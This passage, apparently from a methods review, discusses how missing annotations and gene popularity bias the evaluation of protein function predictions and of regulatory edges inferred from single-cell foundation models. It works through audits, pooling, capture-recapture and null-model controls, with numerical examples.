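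The delay removes one form of circularity, because no method can have learned from annotations that did not exist yet, but the reference data is still incomplete. Only 1.8% of the proteins in the first round gained annotations in time, and those depended on what biologists chose to study. Even a newly annotated protein may have further functions that nobody has tested. *Phylogenetic Profiling* allows for such gaps with the open world assumption, which, unlike closed-world scoring, does not treat a missing annotation as a missing function. *Benchmarking gene ontology function predictions using negative annotations* (2020) concludes that CAFA systematically underestimates precision because of these gaps.

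How much the scores change as annotations accumulate depends on whether a method finds the new ones as easily as the old. Jiang, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of incomplete knowledge on the evaluation of protein function prediction*, derived the change in F1 for a method with the same recall $r$ on both. If there are $\rho$ new annotations for each old one,

$$\Delta F_1 = F_1\,\rho\,\frac{2r-F_1}{2r+\rho F_1}$$

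This is again the case of uniform gaps, with $\rho = 1/c - 1$. Suppose a method makes 125 predictions and finds 50 of 100 known annotations, and curators then add 100 more.

| | Before | After, equal recall on new annotations | After, half the recall on new annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed predictions | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

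Jiang and colleagues consider the lower recall more realistic, because methods learn from limited and possibly biased annotations. When they assumed lower recall in their simulations, F1 changed very little, and they conclude that large evaluations are surprisingly reliable. The last column supports that conclusion only for F1. Precision was too low by a third and recall too high by a third, so the errors nearly cancelled in F1. The early precision would still have misled anyone who used it to decide whether the predictions were worth testing.

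A contest could avoid the problem with confirmed negatives. The 2020 benchmark takes them from family trees of related proteins that experts have annotated with functions. A protein on a branch that lacks a function can serve as a negative for that function. The benchmark uses equal numbers of positives and negatives, so precision measured on it does not carry over to real use. A method with a recall of 0.50 and a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision of 0.98 on a balanced set but only 0.34 if 1% of candidates are true.

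The third CAFA round went further by commissioning experiments. According to *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations*, laboratories ran genome-wide mutant screens in the fungus *Candida albicans* and the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* for effects on biofilm formation and motility. They also tested selected fruit fly genes for a role in long-term memory. The work produced new annotations for more than 1,000 genes. A genome-wide screen covers both well-studied and obscure genes and records negative results, so a prediction it doesn't support is much more likely to be a real error. But each screen covers only one or two functions.

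Researchers can also check a presumed negative against later data. *Negative Example Selection for Protein Function Prediction* used data from October 2010 to select human genes that should lack a function, then looked for that function in the data from October 2012. Any selected gene newly listed with the function counted as an error. The error rate is a lower limit, because some of the other genes may have the function but not have been tested for it.

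Interpretability researchers could run a similar test on features or edges with archived database releases. They would finalize their claims using an old release, then count how many unmatched claims gain an entry in a newer one. *Evaluating completeness, coherence, and consistency of genome-scale function annotations* used this kind of split for five function prediction programs, with training data from June 2023 and test data from November 2023.

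The number of new matches will usually be small, so the rate at which unmatched claims gain an entry needs to be compared with the rate for all unrecorded candidates. Let $t$ be the share of unmatched claims that are true, $a$ the share of all unrecorded candidates that are true, and $g$ the chance that curators add any particular missing relation during the wait. The two rates are $gt$ and $ga$, so their ratio is $t/a$, whatever $g$ is. In the earlier example of uniform gaps, 400 of 525 unmatched claims and 800 of all 40,000 unrecorded candidates were true. If curators add 3% of the missing relations, 12 of the claims and 24 of the candidates gain an entry. The first rate is 38 times the second, even though 98% of the unmatched claims still look wrong.

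Multiplying that ratio by $a$ would give the true share, but $a$ is as hard to estimate here as in the class-prior correction. Literature bias also affects the comparison because curators add relations faster for well-studied genes. A method that favours such genes will gain entries faster than average even if its claims are poor, so the comparison candidates should involve equally well-studied genes.

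### Auditing a random sample

A researcher who doesn't want to wait can check a sample of the unmatched claims, which must be random for the result to apply to the rest. *Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment* reports that assessors in Mousefunc, a contest that preceded CAFA, examined 36 high-scoring apparent false positives by hand and found support in the literature for about 60%. This suggested that the reference was incomplete, but the percentage cannot be applied to lower-scoring predictions, which are probably wrong more often.

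The checker's own errors also need a correction. Suppose a checker supports a share $s$ of the true claims it sees (its sensitivity) and a share $f$ of the false ones (its false-positive rate). If a share $t$ of the unmatched claims is true, the share it supports will on average be

$$p = ts + (1-t)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

In this invented example, a method predicts 1,000 regulatory edges, 600 from well-studied regulators and 400 from little-studied ones. The checker has $s$ = 0.8 and $f$ = 0.1 and audits 100 unmatched edges from each group.

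| | Well-studied regulators | Little-studied regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed edges | 600 | 400 |
| Edges in the reference | 150 | 8 |
| Observed precision | 25% | 2% |
| Unmatched edges | 450 | 392 |
| Supported in the audit | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Corrected true share of unmatched edges | 14% | 29% |
| Estimated true unmatched edges | 64 | 112 |
| Corrected precision (95% interval) | 36% (27–44%) | 30% (17–43%) |

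Scored against the reference, the method looked more than twelve times as precise for well-studied regulators as for little-studied ones. After the audit, precision in the two groups differs by six percentage points, well within the uncertainty. Based on the audit, the reference contains 150 of about 214 true claims for well-studied regulators (70%), but only 8 of about 120 for little-studied ones (7%).

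Without correcting for the checker's errors, the audit would give precisions of 40% and 31%. The correction matters more in the first group because, when few of the audited claims are true, even a low false-positive rate produces a large share of the supported claims. About nine of the 20 supported edges from well-studied regulators would be false.

The intervals in the table assume that $s$ and $f$ are known exactly. To measure them, a researcher can mix claims with known answers into the audit without telling the checker which they are. Established relations show how often the checker recognises a true claim, and pairs that an experiment has ruled out show how often it accepts a false one. If true relations are rare, random pairs can be used instead of ruled-out pairs. Estimating $s$ and $f$ from 100 test claims of each kind widens the intervals slightly, to 26–46% and 16–44%.

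A more serious problem is that $s$ may differ between the groups. A checker that searches the literature can only support published relations, and little-studied regulators have fewer publications. Measuring $s$ on established relations would hide this difference, because most of those relations involve well-studied genes. If $s$ were actually 0.4 for little-studied regulators, the same 30 supported edges would imply a precision of 67% instead of 30%. A literature audit can therefore find entries that curators overlooked, but it is still biased against little-studied genes, even if a language model does the reading.

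Laboratory audits avoid this dependence. Hibbs, Myers and colleagues (2009) tested hundreds of predictions about which yeast genes help to build and organise mitochondria, the compartments that supply a cell with energy, in *Directing Experimental Biology*. A companion paper, *Computationally Driven, Quantitative Experiments Discover Genes Required for Mitochondrial Biogenesis*, reports that the experiments confirmed 109 proteins, an accuracy of 56%. Sixty-eight of the genes had no previously known function, so a literature search could not have confirmed them. About a third of the genes confirmed in the first round, however, already had strong published support but lacked the relevant annotation.

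Laboratory tests still have an $s$ and an $f$. Most of the yeast tests deleted one gene and looked for a defect, so they would miss a gene if another gene can compensate for its loss. The researchers also tested a random set of genes, which shows how often the assay gives a positive result for genes chosen without a prediction. The tested predictions came from the top of each method's list, so the 56% does not describe lower-ranked predictions. The results also showed that the incomplete annotations had made some methods' scores too low by more than others, even among methods trained on the same data, so dividing every score by one labelled share could not have corrected the scores.

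### Pooled judgments

Researchers who evaluate search engines have audited unmatched results in a similar way for decades. People cannot judge every document in a large collection for every query. At the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992, each system submits a ranked list of documents. The organisers merge the top of each list, often the first 100 documents, into a pool. Assessors judge everything in the pool for relevance, and documents outside it count as irrelevant in the standard scores.

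Pooling concentrates the judging effort on documents that at least one system ranked highly. The same people also judge every participating system's top results under the same rules. For regulatory edges, a researcher could merge the top-ranked edges from several methods, hide which method produced each one, and audit the merged list.

The pool becomes a biased reference for methods that did not contribute to it. Suppose a new method makes 100 claims, half of them true, and 60 of the claims are in an old pool. If 30 of those 60 are true, closed-world scoring gives a precision of 0.30, because it counts the 20 true claims outside the pool as false. Evaluators can estimate this reduction by removing the documents that only one participant contributed and scoring that participant again. They can also score only the judged claims, which would give the correct 0.50 here, but this works only if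 the unjudged claims are about as accurate as the judged ones.

The yeast experiments suggest that the penalty could be large in biology. The laboratory tested 88 of the three prediction methods' top candidate genes, and only 8% of those appeared on all three lists. Predictions made by only one method were correct about as often as the others. A pool drawn from two of the methods would therefore have missed many of the third's correct predictions.

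### Estimating the total from two databases

Audits and pools check claims that some method has made, so they can't show how many true relations every method missed. Capture–recapture estimates the total. Ecologists developed it for counting animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. For two databases with $n_1$ and $n_2$ entries, of which $m$ are in both, the estimated number of true relations is

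$$\hat R = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The share of the second database's entries that the first also contains, $m/n_2$, estimates the share of all relations that the first contains. Dividing $n_1$ by that share gives an estimate of the total number of relations. This works if being in one database makes a relation neither more nor less likely to be in the other.

Literature bias violates that condition because both databases cover the same well-studied genes more fully. Suppose two databases each independently record half of the true relations for well-studied genes and 5% of those for little-studied genes.

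| | Well-studied genes | Little-studied genes | All genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True relations | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Entries in each database | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| Entries in both | 500 | 20 | 520 |
| Estimated true relations | 2,000 | 8,000 | 3,769 |

The combined estimate is too low by more than 6,000 relations. It also puts each database's labelled share at 0.37, when the true value is 0.14. The large overlap makes both databases look more complete than they are, because it comes almost entirely from the well-studied genes. This kind of estimate is too low whenever relations that are more likely to be in one database are also more likely to be in the other.

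Estimating each group separately gives the right total here because every relation within a group has the same chance of being recorded. In real data, that chance varies within groups, so some underestimation would remain. The estimate for little-studied genes is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 1,700, because it depends on only 20 shared entries.

Databases that copy from each other or curate the same papers overlap even more, which lowers the estimate further. TRRUST and CollecTRI, for example, are unsuitable as a pair because TRRUST is one of CollecTRI's sources. Wrong entries raise the estimate. If a tenth of each database were wrong and the two shared no mistakes, it would be 23% too high. For literature-based databases with few wrong entries, the estimate is best treated as a rough lower limit on the number of true relations. A labelled share calculated from it will be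 too high, and a precision corrected with that share will still be too low.

### What "unannotated" can mean

SAE features have a similar problem to edges. A feature without a label might be a discovery, but there are several less interesting explanations.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A pattern that biologists have not described | A new experiment confirms a prediction based on the feature |
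| A known pattern that the database lacks | Papers, another database or a later release contain it |
| A mixture of several patterns | The inputs that activate it most fall into groups with different labels |
| An artefact of the autoencoder or the input data | A similar feature appears in a model with shuffled weights |
| A known pattern that the labelling method missed | A different kind of description predicts where the feature activates |

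The share of unannotated features depends heavily on the reference. For three layers of ESM-2, Setlur and colleagues found that InterPro labels, which were assigned to whole proteins, annotated 56–57% of the features. They also used 44 numbers, mostly describing the shape of the surrounding protein chain, to train a classifier to predict where each feature activates. The classifier did significantly better than chance for 84–94% of the features, so many features that InterPro left unannotated could be annotated without changing the model.

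However, most of these new annotations are weak. Chance gives an AUPRC of about 0.01 in this test, and 82–95% of the features with a significant geometric annotation scored below 0.3. At layer 4, where the fits were best, only about 17% of all features scored above 0.3. Most of the shapes also came from AlphaFold's predicted structures, and Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that this may be circular. A geometric annotation shows that a feature is related to local structure, but usually not that the structure explains the feature.

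Written descriptions provide better evidence that labelling methods miss real patterns. Simon and Zou could label fewer than 20% of the features in their study with Swiss-Prot concepts. They had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features from example proteins and then use each description to predict how strongly the feature would activate on other proteins. The predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the measured activations. A description's accuracy was almost unrelated to how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept (correlation 0.11), so many features without a good match still had a pattern that Claude could describe. However, Claude also received other Swiss-Prot information about the proteins, so some of these patterns may be in the database in a form that the concept labels do not cover.

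To test whether the unannotated Geneformer features were noise, Kendiukhov grouped features that tend to be active at the same time into modules. In the four layers he examined, 95–98.5% of the unannotated features shared a module with annotated ones.

This result is almost unavoidable. Each layer has 6 to 12 modules, which together contain 96–99.5% of its features, so the average module has several hundred. Since about half of all features are annotated, practically any feature in a module will share it with annotated ones. If unannotated features were no different from the rest, about 96–99.5% of them would share a module with annotated features, and the observed range is no higher. Kendiukhov recognises the problem and adds that features may be active together for statistical reasons unrelated to shared biology. He still takes the result as evidence that most unannotated features are not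 random noise, which may be true but does not follow from module membership.

In his other, more selective test, he looked for groups of unannotated features with similar lists of their 20 most strongly activating genes. Only 2–3% of the unannotated features formed such groups. In some groups, the genes were for ribosomal proteins, which are parts of the machinery that makes proteins. Those genes are among the best known in biology, and KEGG has a pathway for the ribosome, so the labels are probably missing because the enrichment test failed to assign them, not because the databases have a gap.

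The same test could easily miss mixed features. In the earlier example with 10,000 genes and 1,000 sets of 100 genes, a feature got a label only if at least four of its top 20 genes belonged to the same set. A feature that responded equally to six pathways would have only about three top genes from each, so it would get no label even though all six pathways were in the database. Checking a random sample of 100 unannotated features in a layer for each of the five explanations would show how common each explanation is to within about ten percentage points.

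## Baselines and null models that remove popularity

Before concluding that a model encodes which genes regulate which, a researcher needs to know how much of its score could come from popularity alone. Each control below holds a different property fixed, so outscoring each one supports a different claim.

| Control | What it holds fixed | What a surviving score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Single-gene baseline | The rival's information, limited to properties of single genes | Edges predict better than those properties |
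| Added-value test | The baseline's own predictions | Edges contain information that the baseline lacks |
| Degree-preserving null | Each gene's number of recorded relations | Edges pick out particular partners |
| Matched negatives | Expression level or study intensity | Edges separate recorded from unrecorded relations among similar genes |
| Regression on covariates | Whatever the chosen covariates can predict | The rest of the edge score still agrees with the reference |

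Kendiukhov applied all five in the 2026 attention study, mostly to Geneformer.

### A baseline from single genes

The main test used CRISPRi data from K562 cells. For each silenced gene, the edge scores rank about 2,000 other genes, and AUROC measures how well the ranking puts the genes that responded ahead of those that didn't. The mean AUROC over 280 silenced genes was 0.704 for Geneformer's attention and 0.703 for the correlation between two genes' expression in untreated cells, which needs no model. Kendiukhov had chosen the attention layer, layer 13, beforehand using brain tissue, so the choice of layer did not inflate the result.

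Ranking genes by how much their expression varies among untreated cells scored 0.881. Ranking them by average expression scored about 0.84, and ranking them by the share of cells in which they go undetected scored about 0.81. These rankings are the same whichever gene the laboratory silences, so they can't contain information specific to a particular regulator. They work because some genes respond to almost any disturbance, and probably also because changes are easier to detect in some genes than in others. *Null importance* (2026) describes the same problem in models that predict the effects of silencing, which can look effective by learning the response that all perturbations share, without learning anything specific to one of them.

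Without the variance baseline, the conclusion about attention would have depended on the experiment. In K562 cells, attention tied with correlation under gene silencing and lost under gene activation, 0.55 to 0.65. In RPE1 cells, a line from the retina, attention beat correlation, 0.747 to 0.658. But variance scored 0.866 in the same cells, so that win does not show that the model learned regulation. Choosing a better layer does not close the gap, since the highest attention score in any K562 analysis was 0.787, at layer 14, and variance scored 0.887 on the same silenced genes.

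Some interpretability findings beat a simple baseline. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, trained classifiers to predict a cell's type from the activations of scGPT and Cell2Sentence, a language model that reads a cell as a list of gene names. They traced each prediction back to the input genes and checked whether known marker genes for that cell type received the most credit. Ranking genes by credit identified the markers far better than ranking them by expression. A stricter baseline would be a fixed list of genes that are often markers across cell types, like the list Gillis and Pavlidis used for gene function.

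### What edges add to the baseline

Edges could predict responses less accurately than variance and still be useful if they got different genes right. To test this, Kendiukhov pooled all 559,720 pairs of a silenced gene and a possible responder, of which 2.8% were real responses. A logistic regression on variance, average expression and detection rate reached an AUROC of 0.895 on silenced genes held out of training. Adding attention changed the AUROC by −0.0004 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.000), and adding correlation changed it by −0.002. Holding out the responding genes as well, or replacing the regression with decision trees, made little difference. In RPE1 cells, the three gene-level properties reached 0.942, and attention added 0.0001.

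Kendiukhov notes that the test had over 99% power to detect a gain of 0.005. But a gain of 0.005 is about the most that knowledge of direct regulation could have produced. Only 14 of the 280 silenced genes were transcription factors. If they had as many responders as the other silenced genes, they account for 5% of the responses. Suppose, generously, that all of these were direct targets and that attention identified every one. Moving them to the top of the ranking would raise AUROC by

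$$0.05 \times (1 - 0.895) \approx 0.005$$

If only a tenth of them were direct targets, perfect knowledge would add 0.0005, too little to show up in an interval reported to three decimals. The result is therefore strong evidence that attention doesn't help predict the effects of silencing a typical gene, but much weaker evidence that attention contains no information about direct regulation. Kendiukhov found the same pattern among the transcription factors alone, but 14 is a small sample.

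AUPRC should be more sensitive to a few exact hits at the top of the list. The largest gain in any version of the test was 0.009 in AUPRC, an improvement of less than 4%.

### Random networks with the same popular genes

When findings are scored against a curated database, the property to control for is usually a gene's degree, the number of relations recorded for it. A degree-preserving null keeps every gene's degree but scrambles its partners. The usual procedure picks two recorded relations, A→B and C→D, and swaps their targets to give A→D and C→B, unless either of those already exists. After many swaps, each regulator still has as many targets as before and each target as many regulators, but the pairings are random. If a method scores as well against the scrambled network as against the real one, its score is no evidence that it can identify a gene's particular partners.

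Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024) used such networks to estimate how likely a relation is from degree alone, in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*. The estimate is the share of scrambled networks that contain the relation. For a regulator with $u$ targets, a gene with $v$ regulators and $m$ relations in total, it is approximately

$$P = \frac{uv}{\sqrt{(uv)^2 + (m-u-v+1)^2}}$$

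In a network of 1,000 relations, a regulator with 50 targets and a gene with four regulators have a 0.21 probability of being linked. For a regulator with two targets and a gene with one regulator, the probability is 0.002.

When Zietz and colleagues ranked all pairs by this probability, the ranking recovered 17 of 20 biomedical networks with an AUROC of at least 0.95. When they hid a random 30% of each network and calculated the degrees from the rest, the ranking still found the hidden relations with an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of the 20. Testing on a random held-out part of a database therefore does almost nothing to remove the effect of popularity, because the same genes are popular in both parts.

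A reference built in a different way protects much better against popularity bias. Degrees from TRRUST predicted the relations in a network from systematic experiments with an AUROC of only 0.59. For protein interactions, degrees from STRING predicted a systematic network no better than chance.

Kendiukhov ran the degree-preserving null on edges from immune cells. The edges scored 0.76 against TRRUST and averaged 0.69 against 200 scrambled versions of it. About three quarters of the score above chance therefore did not depend on which genes were paired. The remaining 0.07 was statistically significant (p < 0.005). For Geneformer's attention in K562 cells, the real score was about 0.66 and the null score was 0.63, a difference of only about 0.03.

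These scores depend on very few relations. TRRUST lists only 61 of the 75,962 candidate pairs in the immune data, and three transcription factors (GATA1, PPARG and EGR1) account for 37 of those 61. Ranking pairs only by their factor's number of recorded targets would score about 0.89, well above the score of the real edges. This ranking is circular because it comes from the reference itself, but it shows how much favouring these three factors could raise a score.

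Scoring each factor separately removes the advantage of favouring popular factors, but leaves very little data for each one. When Kendiukhov resampled the cells, seven of the 18 factors with recorded targets had an AUROC reliably above 0.5, but four of those seven have only one or two targets. With one target, the AUROC depends only on that gene's rank among about 2,000, and resampling cells shows that the rank is stable but not that it is better than chance. The study's text reports 13 factors with a single target, whereas its table lists ten with one and three with two. The study also describes the scored edges as correlations in one place and as attention in another, so the results are weak evidence about the model itself.

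A degree-preserving null can be too strict. GATA1 is a master regulator of blood cell development and may really have more targets than most factors. A model that had learned this would be right, but this knowledge wouldn't raise its score above the null. A model that doesn't beat the null may therefore still have learned correct information of the generic kind that Pavlidis and Gillis described.

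### Negatives that resemble the positives

Another control is to compare each recorded edge only with unrecorded edges from the same transcription factor. In the earlier example, a method that knew only the names of the best-covered factors had an AUROC of 0.88. With this control, every comparison is a tie and the AUROC falls to 0.50. A researcher can also control for study intensity by choosing unrecorded pairs whose genes have about as many publications as those in the recorded pairs.

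Zhang, Yang and Li (2026) used matched controls in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* and found that results from attention, SAE features and probes can reflect how common a gene is in the data or how many relations it has. They argue that separating learned regulation from these effects requires both matched baselines and interventions on the model.

In the K562 data, Kendiukhov matched each responding gene with five non-responding genes of similar variance, average expression and detection rate. The score for attention fell from 0.704 to 0.609, and the score for correlation fell to 0.574. In RPE1 cells, both scores fell below 0.57. As before, adding attention to the gene-level properties did not improve the score.

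If the matching had worked, the gene-level properties would score about 0.5 on the matched genes, and adding attention, which scored 0.609, would improve on that. The gain was zero, which suggests that those properties still predicted responses at least as well as attention did. The size of the matched set also suggests that the matching was incomplete. With five different negatives for every responder, 17% of the set would be positive, but 26.5% was, which means fewer than three negatives per responder. Many non-responding genes must have been matched to several responders, presumably because similar ones were scarce. Some of the 0.609 is therefore probably still a gene-level effect.

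When the reference is a database, matching can also put more unrecorded true relations among the negatives, because genes that resemble known targets are more likely than average to be unrecorded targets. If matching raised the share of true relations among the negatives from 1% to 10%, that alone would lower the measured AUROC to 0.68 when the true value is 0.70.

### Removing covariates by regression

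Regression keeps all the candidate pairs and adjusts the edge scores instead. The researcher fits a model that predicts each edge score $s$ from covariates $z$, such as the variance and average expression of the genes involved, and keeps only the remainder:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - \hat g(z)$$

To avoid overfitting, Kendiukhov fitted $\hat g$ on four fifths of the pairs at a time and applied it to the remaining fifth. The adjustment lowered the AUROC of attention against TRRUST in K562 cells from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about 76% of the score above chance. In RPE1 cells, the loss was about 88%. The AUROC of correlation edges barely changed in K562 cells, from 0.63 to 0.62. A linear fit on the covariates explained only 3% of the variation in attention scores, and decision trees explained 23%, so a fairly small part of the variation accounted for most of the agreement with TRRUST.

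Kendiukhov got a very different result when controlling for another covariate, the correlation between the two genes' expression. Attention kept 97% of its association with TRRUST (0.353, down from 0.363), 89% of its association with shared Gene Ontology terms, and 72% of its association with shared KEGG pathways. Its association with Reactome pathways was no longer significant.

The 76% loss and the 97% retention come from different measures, so they aren't directly comparable, but they don't contradict each other. Two genes can both vary a lot without rising and falling together. If attention favours highly variable genes, and TRRUST does too, then controlling for variance removes the match between them, while controlling for pairwise correlation doesn't. "Confounded by expression" is too vague a conclusion, because expression can mean a property of one gene or of a pair. The study's title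 says that attention captures co-expression, but the 97% result contradicts this if co-expression means pairwise correlation. In the supplement, Kendiukhov more accurately identifies gene-level properties as the main confounder.

Any of these adjustments can remove real signal along with the confounder. Suppose a regulator has 50 true targets among 2,000 genes, and 40 of the 50 are among the 200 most variable genes. An edge score that only marks those 200 genes has an AUROC of 0.86, and controlling for variance reduces it to 0.50. The control has removed a true finding if the genes vary because this regulator switches them on and off, and has worked as intended if they vary for other reasons, but the scores are the same either way.

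One way to distinguish a general confounder from individual regulatory relations is to check whether the same genes also rank high for unrelated regulators. In the K562 data, a single ranking of genes by variance predicted which genes responded to the silencing of many different genes. A general confounder is therefore the more plausible explanation there, though some individual relations may still have been lost.

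### Does the model use the heads that match?

Even if a score passed every control, it would not show that the model relies on its attention, so Kendiukhov ran the ablation test described earlier. Removing the 50 heads that best matched TRRUST did not significantly change the score (0.704 to 0.701), while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697.

The contrast with random heads may depend on which 20 heads happened to be in the random set that lowered the score to 0.697. Removing 50 random heads changed the score by only 0.0002, and only one of three other random sets lowered it significantly, so random heads don't matter more in general.

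Further results support the earlier suspicion that some of the interventions could not have affected the score. Besides attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately after the attention step. Switching off this block in layers 13 to 15 left the score at exactly 0.704, while switching it off in layer 8 lowered the score by 0.005. This would be expected if the edges came from layer 13, because the blocks in layers 13 to 15 all act after that layer's attention step.

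The TRRUST-matching heads may still be important, but the experiment shows why a match with a database can't establish that. The heads were selected for their agreement with TRRUST, and that selection didn't measure their effect on an output. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between performance and mechanism in a transformer they trained. A simple lookup of similar cells achieved 81% of the transformer's gain in predicting hidden expression values, but reproduced only 22% of what the transformer computed.

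### Could the tests have detected regulation?

A negative result is convincing only if the test would have detected regulation had it been present. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control, and argues that none exists at genome scale. As partial substitutes, Kendiukhov cites gene-level properties that scored up to 0.94 and differences between cell types that the tests detected. These results show that the tests can detect gene-level effects, but not that they can detect regulation.

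The curated databases may be a poor fit for brain tissue, as Kendiukhov suggests, because even algorithms designed to infer regulatory networks score close to chance against them. On brain cells, GENIE3 scored 0.523 and GRNBoost2 scored 0.526, compared with 0.524 for attention and 0.521 for correlation. Against TRRUST, scGPT's attention scored between 0.46 and 0.51 in brain cells but between 0.86 and 0.93 in kidney cells. The kidney scores are based on 51 recorded relations among about 3.7 million pairs, so neither set of scores is a reliable measure of what scGPT has learned.

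Pooling different kinds of cells could also hide regulation that occurs in only one kind. Kendiukhov therefore grouped similar cells, computed edges within each group, and combined the results. He reports that this raised F1 by a factor of up to 1.85, which the supplement lists for simulated cells. On real Geneformer attention from 497 brain cells, the largest gain in AUROC was 0.06, at layer 8, and layer 13, which already had the highest score, did not improve. Pooling therefore explains little of the weak result in these cells.

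Simulation can provide a positive control if the model has to learn the network. Kendiukhov generated artificial attention scores by adding noise to a known network, so recovering the network from them mainly confirms that the analysis is consistent. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues instead simulated cells with 128 genes and a fully specified regulatory network, perturbed each gene in turn, and trained scGPT from scratch on the simulated cells. This let them compare each gene's influence on the model's predictions with a complete reference. They also ran the analysis on copies of the model with random weights, since the model's architecture can produce patterns before any training.

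Even with a complete reference, the conclusions depended strongly on the choice of baseline and null model. The trained model captured the main direction of the responses, but its error across all genes was larger than that of a baseline that always predicted the average perturbed cell (0.855 compared with 0.606). A simulation of 128 genes with linear interactions is far simpler than a cell, so a method could pass this test and still fail on real data, though it would be hard to trust a method on any data if it failed here.

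The positive results could be circular if some TRRUST entries were themselves based on co-expression. To check, Kendiukhov repeated the immune-cell analysis with only the 58% of TRRUST pairs that have a known direction (activation or repression), reasoning that establishing a direction takes more direct experimental evidence. The AUROC fell from 0.764 to 0.736, and the average for individual factors hardly changed (0.692 to 0.682). Kendiukhov concludes that circular entries do not drive the results.

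That conclusion goes too far. An experiment that establishes a direction makes the entry more reliable, but the laboratory may still have chosen the pair because the genes were co-expressed. The check also left only 33 relations, and the fall of 0.028 is large compared with the 0.07 that remained after the degree-preserving null. GATA1 went from 18 recorded targets to five, which would have changed the null, but the study does not report a new value for it.

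### An audit of 141 hypotheses

Null comparisons matter even more when a researcher tries many ideas on the same model. Kendiukhov had a language model propose and test 141 hypotheses about the geometry of gene representations in scGPT and Geneformer, for instance that regulators lie close to their targets. The system chose new hypotheses based on earlier results. If all 141 were false and each had faced one test at the 5% level, about seven would have passed by chance, although Kendiukhov also required agreement across tissues and separate sets of genes.

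The tests used null models of increasing strictness. The weakest shuffled the representations among genes. Another rewired the graph of neighbouring genes but kept each gene's number of neighbours. A third shuffled the regulatory labels only among pairs with similar co-expression and degree. The strictest audit required the result to exceed the 95th percentile of every null.

About 40 hypotheses had results in the predicted direction, roughly 27 survived their main null, and fewer than 15 survived the strict audit. Even large effects could fail. One measure of curvature improved AUROC in all 24 tests, by 0.079 on average, but did not beat the nulls in any of the six combinations of tissue and gene split. Loops in the arrangement of genes were significant in 11 of 12 layers for lung cells against shuffled representations, but in none of 24 tests against rewired graphs. The advantage of one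 distance measure fell from 0.017 to 0.008 when the null matched pairs on co-expression.

The strongest surviving method raised AUROC by 0.094 and outperformed its null models in every test. It predicted regulatory relations from the models' geometry and TRRUST's own activation and repression labels, so some of the gain may come from TRRUST. When the system added information from STRING and the Gene Ontology, the gain grew to as much as 0.134, but none of the nine groups still outperformed the null models.

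In the final strict audit, the signal exceeded the highest null by 0.012 on average in immune cells, but fell below it by 0.008 in lung cells and by 0.023 in a second lung dataset. Kendiukhov offers two explanations. Immune regulation may be organised into more distinct modules, which would leave a clearer trace in the model. Alternatively, the databases may cover immune genes better, in which case the failure in lung cells would partly reflect missing entries.

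Missing entries can have this effect even when they are spread uniformly. They hardly change the expected AUROC, but they leave fewer recorded relations, which makes the null scores more variable and raises the threshold. With $n$ recorded relations and many more unrecorded pairs, random labels give an AUROC with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{12n}$. For the 61 relations in the immune-cell analysis above, this is 0.037, so a method needs an AUROC of about 0.56 to beat 95% of random labelings. With 610 relations, 0.52 would be enough. A model with a true AUROC of 0.54 would usually fail against the smaller reference and pass against the larger one.

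Researchers could test this explanation by deleting immune relations from the reference until immune coverage is as sparse as lung coverage, then repeating the audit. If the immune signal also disappeared, missing entries alone could account for the difference between the tissues.

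## Perturbation experiments as a second reference

A genome-scale CRISPRi screen avoids some of TRRUST's literature bias because the laboratory silences genes from a systematic list. A gene with no publications gets the same test as a well-studied one, and the screen also records which genes did not respond.

Other perturbation data may lack this protection. *Characterizing the targets of transcription regulators* (2023), from the group behind Chu and colleagues' survey, gathers 242 published perturbation experiments on eight regulators in humans and mice. MECP2 accounts for 88 of them and NEUROD1 for ten. A reference built from such papers would favour well-studied regulators much as TRRUST does.

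### Errors in perturbation data

Many responses to a perturbation are indirect, because the effect passes through other genes. *Dual threshold optimization and network inference reveal convergent evidence* (2020) compares two kinds of data on yeast transcription factors: which genes respond when the factor is deleted, and which genes have the factor bound to their regulatory DNA. The median numbers were 318 responding genes, 17 bound genes and three in both groups. In the median case, only 1% of the responding genes were bound, so most were probably indirect targets. Judged against the deletion data, a model that had learned only direct regulation would seem to miss nearly all of the responses.

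Measuring sooner reduces the problem, because intermediate proteins take time to form. When the researchers used data collected 15 minutes after a laboratory switched on one factor, Gln3, the share of all genes that responded fell from 43% to 24%. Among the genes that Gln3 binds, the share rose from 53% to 60%.

Real relations can also produce no visible response. *Functional redundancy of transcription factors* reports that only 4% of binding in yeast coincided with an effect of deleting the factor, ranging from 0% to 36% across factors. It attributes this to redundancy, since a second factor can often do the work of the missing one. Effects that do occur tend to be small. In the collection of 242 experiments, the median experiment had 216 responding genes at a lenient threshold, but only 26 when the change also had to be at least twofold.

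Whether a screen detects a change depends on how strongly cells express the gene. Suppose silencing a regulator halves the expression of two targets, one with an average of 10 detected RNA copies per cell and the other with 0.1. If random counting is the only source of noise and the untreated average $\mu$ is known, the drop measured in $n$ cells amounts to

$$z = \frac{\mu/2}{\sqrt{(\mu/2)/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{n\mu}{2}}$$

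standard errors. With 20 cells, that is 10 for the first gene and 1 for the second. The first change is obvious and the second is invisible, although the regulator affects both genes equally. Raising the second to 4 standard errors would take 320 cells. Real data are noisier than this, partly because CRISPR doesn't silence a gene equally well in every cell.

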